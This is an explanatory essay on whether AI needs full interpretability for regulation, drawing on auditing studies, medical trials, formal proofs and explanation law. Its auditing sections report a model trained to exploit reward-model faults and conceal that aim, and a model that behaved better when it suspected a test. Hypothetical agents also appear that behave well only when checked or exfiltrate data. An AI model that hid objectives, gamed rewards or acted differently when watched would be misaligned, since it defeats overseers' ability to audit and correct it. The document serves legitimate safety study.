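An auditor of a frontier model usually can't run such a trial, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic got round this by giving a model a hidden objective themselves and challenging teams of researchers to discover it.

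The objective involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training as a substitute for human judges. A language model that cared only about pleasing them would exploit their faults even when this made its answers worse for users. The researchers created such a model in three steps:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed faults in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
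2. They trained it to exploit 47 of these faults. It then exploited the other five too, though it had only read about them, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.
3. They trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model without being told the objective. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

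The successful teams tried to provoke strange behaviour, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a model's internal activity into features. For example, a feature that is active while a model adds chocolate to an unsuitable recipe may also be active on training documents about the faults of reward models. Auditors can then find those documents by looking up the passages that activate the feature, without understanding the rest of the network.

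This is good evidence that a partial look inside a model can help people find a serious problem, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to the success. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, and the documents in that data were an important clue. A real hidden aim might not come from documents that describe it so plainly. The teams also knew there was something to find, and the experiment involved only one model and four teams.

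After the game, Marks and colleagues found that some methods worked without access to the model's internals. In one, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation. Its training to hide its objective applied mainly when it was playing the assistant, so it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user.

A larger comparison, *AuditBench* (Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), had an AI agent audit 56 models with planted behaviours. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent messages to the model and studied its replies. Some tools that worked well when tested separately did not make the agent more successful. A developer therefore needs to test its interpretability tools with the auditors who will use them, much as the lender needs to test explanations on its officers.

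### Suppressing a model's suspicion of a test

Anthropic's researchers used partial explanations for a different purpose when they studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In about 13% of the conversations in an automated test of its behaviour, the model wrote that it might be undergoing a test, so its good behaviour there might not carry over to real use.

The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that represented this suspicion and weakened them. One way to do this works as follows:

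1. Collect texts that look like tests and similar texts that look like ordinary use.
2. Record the model's activations on both sets, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that describes how the model's activity changes when a situation looks like a test.
3. Subtract some of this direction from the model's activations while it works.
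4. Run the behavioural tests again and compare the results.

The model behaved badly more often when some of these directions were suppressed, so it had behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The increase was moderate, and Anthropic still considered the model better behaved than its predecessors.

The researchers only needed to find an internal signal that the model had identified a likely test, and a way to weaken that signal. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises tests or how it uses that information. This partial explanation gave them information that the original tests could not.

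An inspector should still ask whether some of the bad behaviour comes from confusion, since subtracting any large direction can disrupt a model. The developer can check this by subtracting random directions of the same size. The inspector should also ask whether the model still suspects a test. This is harder to rule out, because the model might stop mentioning the test but still recognise it through some other signal. Good behaviour after the intervention may therefore still be a response to the test.

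### When a simple detector works better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues on the team reported testing whether these tools help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest methods available.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers collect requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless and adjust the weights until the sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The probe then flags any new request whose sum is above a chosen threshold, but it doesn't explain how the model processes the request.

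A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Smith and colleagues found no single feature that detected harmful intent well, so an engineer could not simply monitor one. Detectors that combined several features matched the labelled examples, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on kinds of requests absent from the training data. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only part of the gap. The team decided to give this research lower priority.

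One reason is that an autoencoder reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, and the part it loses may contain the information a detector needs. The autoencoder may also split a broad idea such as harmful intent into many narrow features, each covering only some cases.

The probe's advantage depends on having labelled examples. Someone can train a probe if they already know what to look for, such as attempts by the payment agent to send money to unapproved accounts. An auditor looking for an unknown aim has no examples to label. Sparse autoencoders may still help that auditor, as they did in the auditing game, by suggesting things to investigate.

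In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, turned this experience into a general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They no longer aim for complete understanding, the goal that Gao defends. They recommend choosing a problem that matters for safety and finding a task that stands in for it and gives measurable results. They also recommend starting with the simplest method, such as asking the model or training a probe, and using more elaborate ones only if that fails. They cite the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful research of this kind.

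This approach suits regulators because it produces evidence that inspectors can check. A developer can report how many harmful requests its probe catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The weak point is the choice of task, because a tool that finds planted aims may fail on aims that arose by accident. Barez and colleagues list as an open question how well such stand-in tasks represent the real problem.

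### What a clean search is worth

All these successes involved finding something, but a regulator often wants assurance that there is nothing to find. Suppose a developer reports that its researchers have examined 30% of the payment agent's computation and found no deception. Someone who wants full interpretability will answer that there could be deception in the other 70%.

This objection is sound, and a simple calculation shows how strong it is. Assume that one agent in 100 has a hidden aim and that the researchers looked at a random 30% of its parts. How far a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how the aim is built into the network:

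| How the aim is built | Chance that the search misses it | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean search |
|---|---|---|
| In one part, which gives it away | 70% | 0.70% |
| In five parts, any one of which gives it away | 17% | 0.17% |
| In five parts, recognisable only when seen together | 99.8% | 1.00% |

In the last case the search was practically worthless, because it almost certainly missed at least one of the five parts. Nobody knows which case applies to a real model, but the last is a realistic possibility because training can spread one concept over many neurons.

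The 30% figure is also hard to interpret. It could refer to the model's weights, its features, or the prompts for which researchers found a satisfying explanation, and these can give very different numbers. Researchers also tend to study the parts that are active most often rather than a random sample, and a mechanism triggered by one particular account number is almost never active. Finding nothing wrong in the most active 30% could therefore be less reassuring than the table suggests.

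Examining the 5% of the model that leads to harmful actions, such as approving a transfer, might be more useful than examining a random 30%. But researchers can't trace a transfer that the agent never attempts while they are studying it, so they would miss an aim that no test had triggered.

The developer can also have its auditors examine models with planted aims and report how many of those aims they find. This is more informative than the percentage of the network examined because it measures whether a search works, though the result applies only to aims that resemble the planted ones. Barez and colleagues count false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety, and reporting only the percentage examined would encourage such confidence.

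### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most prominent recent attempt to argue that a frontier developer's models are safe enough to use, and it had to deal with the same difficulty. It assesses the risk that misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report is 186 pages long and treats this risk more formally than the other two it covers, automated research and chemical or biological weapons.

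Anthropic's argument does not depend on a complete explanation of any model. One of its central claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and unknown to the company, is very unlikely. It supports the claim with:

- experience with its earlier models;
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment;
- an analysis of how it trained the current models;
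- an assessment of how those models behave and work.

The argument also includes the claims that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misalignment. Its stated limitations include that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

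Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's judgement in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

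Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers assessed the company's whole argument, so their verdict does not measure how well interpretability works.

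It still supports the objection about partial coverage. Anthropic has one of the strongest interpretability teams in the world, yet its evidence from inside and outside its models did not persuade independent reviewers that the models had no hidden aims. The reviewers thought the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers won't be able to rely on that argument as models become more capable, and they will need better evidence about what their models aim to do.

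But the review doesn't support the view that a complete explanation is the only acceptable evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the level of risk without one and said which parts of the argument were weak, and a regulator could do the same.

### What partial explanations can be used for

| Task | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Finding faults in a readable model before use | Useful, as with the pneumonia model and the overpriced flats |
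| Noticing wrong advice in individual cases | Unreliable; explanations often make people accept more errors |
| Finding an aim that researchers planted | Useful together with training data and behavioural tests |
| Checking whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test | Promising, though a model may still recognise the test in other ways |
| Detecting a known kind of harmful request | A simple probe can work well without explaining the model |
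| Showing that a model has no hidden aim | Not achieved |

A rule for the lender can require staff to examine the model before use and explain refusals to applicants. An explanation on a loan officer's screen should count as a safeguard only if a trial has shown that officers catch more errors with it.

The agent's owner should ask the developer what its auditors found, what they had access to, and how many planted aims they missed in comparable searches. If the auditors find a sign of a hidden aim, she has good reason to restrict the agent at once, even if nobody can fully explain it yet. If they find nothing, she should not let the agent move money unsupervised for that reason alone.

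## Evidence of safety that does not depend on explanation

Nobody can completely explain the payment agent to its owner, and an audit that finds nothing wrong doesn't settle whether she can trust it. Hinton wanted regulators to judge AI systems by their performance instead. Doctors have long judged drugs this way, and performance tests can also provide good evidence about an AI system nobody understands, if the test conditions resemble those in which people will use it.

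### The argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to steady moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. The philosopher Alex London used these examples in 2019 to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand loads and materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, so their explanations are good evidence that it will. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, so a plausible explanation of why a treatment should work is weaker evidence than a test.

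Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible, believing this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates.

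London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model misses more disease. But he wants regulators to limit even an accurate model to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would compare the model with current care in trials before its release and keep auditing it afterwards. In his view, the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk was right about their chance of dying under usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide who needed that care.

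Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, makes a similar argument in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). Of the 4,900 drugs that doctors routinely prescribe, he says, "we don't fully know how most of them really work", but randomised trials have convinced doctors that they help. If a model predicts that a patient will die within a day, and nine of its last ten such predictions were right, the doctor knows enough to call the family. But he thinks the law should require a causal explanation when a system automatically denies someone a loan, bail, housing or a job interview.

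### When a reliable process justifies belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the argument from medicine into a theory of when people may believe a computer's output. They call it computational reliabilism. Suppose a black box calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though nobody can follow its calculations. Evidence of reliability comes from:

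- checking the system's results against known solutions and experimental data;
- testing whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a by-product of some poor simplification;
- the record of earlier successes and failures in building and running such systems;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

A good test score is not enough, because experts also have to judge the system. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that a program rating people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well on a test, but experts would reject it because faces are not a reliable guide to crime.

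Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a second program to explain a black box only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the second program is right. This is a fair objection to after-the-fact explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model that is interpretable by design.

They accept that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. When a reliable model predicts that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, some doctors give antibiotics at once. Others wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups are trying to keep the baby safe, and the prediction isn't enough to settle which group is right.

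A model can also become unreliable without anyone changing it, whereas aspirin goes on working in the same way. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a model that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may still predict severe cancer there, and some patients may have surgery they don't need. Doctors would struggle to notice, because a patient whose harmless tumour was removed looks the same as one whose dangerous tumour was cured. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal such overtreatment, so on this point even critics of Durán and Jongsma are asking for better tests.

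### When to accept a black box

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed three situations in 2019 in which people should accept a black box. The first is when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the benefit of a right one, as with an advertisement shown to the wrong person. The second is when the black box gives the best results available, even if its mistakes have serious consequences. The third is when people use it to find questions worth investigating. For example, a network trained on images of the retina could tell men from women, which no eye specialist had known was possible. Researchers then set out to learn how male and female retinas differ.

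The agent's owner can apply the rule about costs by calculating the average gain per repair. Suppose each successful repair saves $400 of an engineer's time, and 2% of repairs fail. If a failure costs $2,000, the company gains an average of 0.98 × $400 − 0.02 × $2,000 = $352 per repair. If a failure costs $50,000, it loses an average of $608. The owner could therefore let an unexplained agent make changes that engineers can easily reverse, but deny it access to customer records that have no backup.

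Holm warns that both rules about performance assume people can work out the harm a model may cause and agree on what counts as the best result. A biased model may cause hidden harm, and a model may fail badly on unusual cases that nobody included in the comparison.

### A randomised trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

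Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published the final results in The Lancet in January. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, brings together the main figures from the trial:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
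|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

This result is informative even if nobody understands how the AI scores a mammogram. The women were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have been alike in age, health and every other relevant factor, including unmeasured ones. A difference too large to be due to chance must therefore come from how the mammograms were read.

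The trial also tested the radiologists and the software together, which matters because an accurate model doesn't always make its users more accurate. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, the language model GPT-4 scored 92% by itself on written diagnostic cases. Doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The mammography result is strong evidence that radiologists find more cancers with this software, but the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm). The news site ecancer reported that AI support cut later diagnoses by 12%. That is the difference between 1.76 and 1.55, but given the statistical uncertainty, the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

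A trial also provides little evidence about people, places and software it did not include. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes similar gains in Denmark and Germany. The German study, of 463,094 women, found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither the Danish nor the German study was randomised, but both make it more likely that the Swedish result applies elsewhere. The trial used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. The top score also determines which mammograms a second radiologist reads, so a hospital that updates the software is no longer using exactly what the trial tested, even if the change looks like an improvement.

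Hospitals can make serious mistakes if they skip this kind of testing. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that was already in use when independent researchers checked it. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The lender can run its own trial, but to learn whether the people it refuses would have repaid, it would have to lend to some of them at random. If it approved 100 such applicants and 40 defaulted, the trial would cost $152,000, assuming the lender loses $5,000 on each bad loan and earns $800 on each good one. The lender would then know roughly how many of its refusals are mistakes, which it could not learn even from a complete explanation of the model.

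### Why clean tests cannot rule out rare disasters

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 test repairs without a serious accident. If its true accident rate is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The tests are therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. A company that ran 100,000 repairs a year could still average up to 100 serious accidents a year. To be equally confident of averaging no more than one a year, it would need 300,000 test repairs without a serious accident.

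Even this assumes that the test repairs resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness undermines the second assumption, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. More tests won't help if the agent recognises them too. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

### A proof checked by computer

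A proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. For computer programs, the method works as follows:

1. Someone states the property the program should have in a precise formal language.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the program has it, as a series of small steps.
3. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

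A proof checker accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. An engineer can rely on a checked proof from an AI system even if she can't follow the system's reasoning or suspects it has a hidden aim.

Suppose the company's payment program moves $30 between two accounts by reading both balances, subtracting 30 from the payer's and adding 30 to the payee's. The company wants a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money. For two different accounts with balances *a* and *b*, the proof is short, since (*a* − 30) + (*b* + 30) = *a* + *b*. But if a customer with $100 transfers money to her own account, the program reads 100 twice, writes 70, then overwrites it with 130, so she gains $30. Testers might never try this case, but the checker will reject any proof that omits it.

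Writing such proofs used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

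A formal proof guarantees only the property it states. One of Anthropic's proofs, about a library for RISC-V chips, shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and receive inputs no larger than a set size. It doesn't show that the programs do anything useful. A payment program proved to keep the total amount of money constant could still send all of it to a thief. If an agent writes both the program and the statement of what the program should do, an engineer still has to read that statement carefully.

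A proof about code that Claude has written also applies only to the code, not to Claude. The payment company could rule out certain faults, whatever the agent's aims, by rejecting every software change that lacks a valid proof. But the agent could still copy customer records to an outside server if no stated property forbids it.

For many tasks, nobody can write down the property they want, as with mammograms, where engineers have no formal definition of what a tumour looks like. But the lender can state precisely that another missed payment must never raise an applicant's score. An attempt to prove this would fail for the two-unit network described earlier, because missed payments raise richer applicants' scores. The lender would discover the fault without having to interpret the network.

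### Permission in stages

A regulator can also give a system little freedom at first and allow it more as evidence builds up. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that Utah began in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they take effect, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

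By the calculation used for the agent's test repairs, 100 prescriptions without an error would be good evidence only that fewer than about 3% are wrong, and 500 would lower that limit to about 0.6%. This is weak assurance for a dangerous drug but reasonable for acne cream, and the short list of treatments limits the harm from uncaught errors.

Weekly samples take longer to find rare faults than common ones. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, four of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. The chance of catching at least one error is about 19% in any week and about 92% over twelve weeks. By then, 48 patients would have received a wrong prescription. A regulator can use such calculations to choose the sample size.

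The agent's owner could use similar stages. At first, an engineer approves every change the agent proposes. Later, the agent makes reversible changes by itself and an engineer reviews them the same day. Eventually, engineers check only a random sample. But a good record under close supervision is weak evidence of safety if the agent behaves well because it expects someone to check. Random checks help if the agent can't tell which tasks an engineer will look at, but they come too late to prevent irreversible actions, so the owner should require approval beforehand for large payments and permanent deletions, however good the agent's record is.

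### Why doctors and patients may still need reasons

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that London's charge of lethal prejudice can also apply to preferring accurate black boxes. Patients benefit only if doctors use a model well, and experts tend to reject advice from a system they find opaque, particularly after seeing it make a mistake. Suppose an opaque model would save 100 lives a year if doctors always followed it, and a readable one would save 80. If doctors followed the opaque model 60% of the time and the readable one 90%, the opaque model would save 60 lives and the readable one 72.

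People can also rely too much on an accurate model. Buijsman cites a 2022 experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

These are good objections to judging a model by its accuracy alone, but a trial that tests doctors and the model together largely answers them. The Swedish radiologists found more cancers with software they couldn't fully explain. The objections also don't show that explanations would solve the problem. In experiments with loan applications and other tasks, explanations sometimes made people accept more errors. Buijsman acknowledges that common types of explanation, such as feature attributions, have improved results little or not at all. He suspects they fail because they don't give people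 real understanding. He may be right, but regulators can't require better explanations of an opaque model until someone knows how to produce them. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. A hospital can check this by running its trial with and without them.

Patients may need reasons even when the advice is accurate. Véliz and colleagues describe a black box that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither the doctor nor the patient can see that judgement. Durán and Jongsma reply that the system should instead rank several suitable treatments, and that the patient should learn the risks and side effects of each. The doctor would need to be able to explain the treatments, but not the algorithm. This is a good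 answer unless the system has already left out the treatment the patient would have chosen.

Whether a doctor can see a model's reasoning also affects who is to blame for its mistakes. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, imagine a well-tested model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold and recommends sending home a patient who needs a ventilator. A doctor who understood the model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway would be more responsible than one who couldn't see it. With an opaque model, more responsibility falls on the developers and testers, so a hospital should settle in advance who will be responsible for errors.

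### Correcting errors over time

A system that starts out less accurate may end up better if people can find and fix its mistakes. Buijsman argues that explanations are important for this. A refused loan applicant who finds a wrong entry in her records can have it corrected without knowing how the model works. But if she accepts the facts and objects to how the lender weighed them, she needs to know its reasoning.

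Engineers can find some faults without seeing how a system works. Tesla's driving software once slowed cars down because it mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, and anyone who looked at the moon could guess the cause. Other faults take far more work to find this way. Yoon and colleagues describe how researchers discovered that an American health insurance algorithm was biased against Black patients. The researchers did this without seeing how the algorithm worked, but they needed large, detailed data sets and considerable ingenuity. Yoon and colleagues think that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made the bias much easier to find.

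Engineers can't always repair a fault once they have found its cause. Buijsman admits that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because there are few ways to change a neural network besides retraining it, and altering its internal parts can have unintended effects. His argument is therefore strongest for readable models. If the lender finds that its formula gives too much weight to years at an address, it can change that number and know exactly which decisions will change. The agent's developer can retrain the model on examples of the mistake, but then has to test it again to find out what else has changed.

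### Giving the black box a different job

Buijsman would still allow opaque AI in important decisions if people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. One system he describes helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting which tests to run, and the doctors base their diagnosis on the test results, which they understand. A health insurer uses AI to approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to staff, who decide without its help, so anyone whose claim fails can ask a person for the reasons. Blackman reviewed both sides of the medical debate in 2025 and likewise found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

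The lender could copy the insurer. If a model automatically approved 16,000 of the lender's 20,000 applications a year, the 40 loan officers would each have 100 cases to decide instead of 500, and could give their own reasons to every applicant they refused. The officers would need to decide without seeing the model's score, and even then they might guess that it was low. The lender could mix in some applications that the model would have approved, and check whether the officers approve those as often as they should.

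In the payment system case, this would mean asking the agent where the fault might be and which test would confirm it. An engineer who runs the test and sees the fault herself can justify the repair without trusting the agent's account of how it found the fault. The company would lose some of the time the agent saves, but the engineer would not have to explain the model.

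## Writing the requirement, and what the law now asks

A rule-maker has to write a requirement so that companies and inspectors will understand it the same way. Lawmakers have already tried to do this for credit decisions, and none of the European, American or Canadian rules described here requires full interpretability. The EU's highest court has ruled that a detailed description of every step in an automated decision does not adequately explain the decision.

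### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to supply this information. The agency went to court, claiming that the information was a trade secret. It had told CK only that its method gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not let her understand how the agency had reached her score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it, saying that the agency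 had done enough, even though the agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling.

CK challenged the city's refusal in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to say what the agency should hand over. The expert listed the data the agency had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. She had good reason to check, because the score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

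The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the law required. The answer came on 27 February 2025, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025):

- The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used.
- The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step.
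- The complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from explaining it.
- The Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.
- If the agency thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

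The Court of Justice of the European Union also said the agency must explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one that led to the refusal. It left the Vienna court to apply these principles to her case.

Before this judgment, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that sceptics pointed out in 2017 that the law mentions explaining a decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The judgment calls the right to an explanation "a genuine right".

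A complete account of a large neural network would not satisfy this right, because nobody could make it concise. But the judgment also makes black boxes harder for companies to use. A lender must describe what its model actually did with an applicant's data, so it can't refuse because the model is complex or give a reason that merely sounds sensible. The judgment does not specify how closely an after-the-fact explanation must match the model, or who should test it.

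### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the same court read that condition broadly, holding that an agency's score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A decision may still fall outside the rule if a loan officer seriously weighs the model's advice against other evidence.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers such cases because it applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Its provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Applicants can give their point of view, request a review of the decision and ask for a person to step in. They can also demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect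 on the decision.

The directive also limits what a lender may consider. It requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances" (quoted in Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). A lender whose formula uses an applicant's years at their current address would have to argue that this is an economic circumstance. The rule can therefore remove a doubtful input from a model without anyone having to explain the model.

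The third right is in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. A person who thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring. It doesn't cover the software agent's repairs either, because the agent isn't deciding anything about a person.

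In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some systems, including those that control access to essential services, and August 2028 for others. Under the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is not one of those exceptions, so the right is formally in force.

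It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A company could argue that no system has that status before December 2027, and an applicant could reply that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns companies not to assume a blanket extension and advises them to check the date of each duty. People may also not know that a high-risk system was involved, because the duty to tell them has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026).

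### Refusal notices in the United States and Canada's coming rules

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades entitled applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. But under the regulation's official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence" without saying that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

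The commentary describes two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The applicant in the earlier example earns $30,000, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years. Suppose the average applicant who only just passes earns $35,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for two years.

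| Comparison | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |

The first method lists income first on her notice and includes length of residence. The second lists missed payments first and omits length of residence. Both notices are true of the model, but she can't learn from either what would have got her the loan. An American lender can meet the duty to give reasons by explaining much less than the European judgment requires.

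*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau increasingly treats explainability as part of fair lending. The statutory duty to give specific reasons is a more dependable protection than this guidance, because an agency can withdraw guidance much more easily than Congress can change a statute.

Canada will soon expect financial companies to explain more to their supervisor, though not directly to the customers they refuse. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The supervisor's guideline on model risk, E-23, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers all models, including AI, and calls for stricter controls on riskier ones. A bank can therefore use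 a model nobody fully understands if it can justify the risk, but it will need records of how it selected, tested and monitored the model.

### Critics who call these explanations empty

Several researchers argued in 2026 that a company can satisfy the law with an explanation that leaves the applicant no better off. SmarterArticles sums up the complaint by calling such explanations "technically correct, legally defensible and almost useless".

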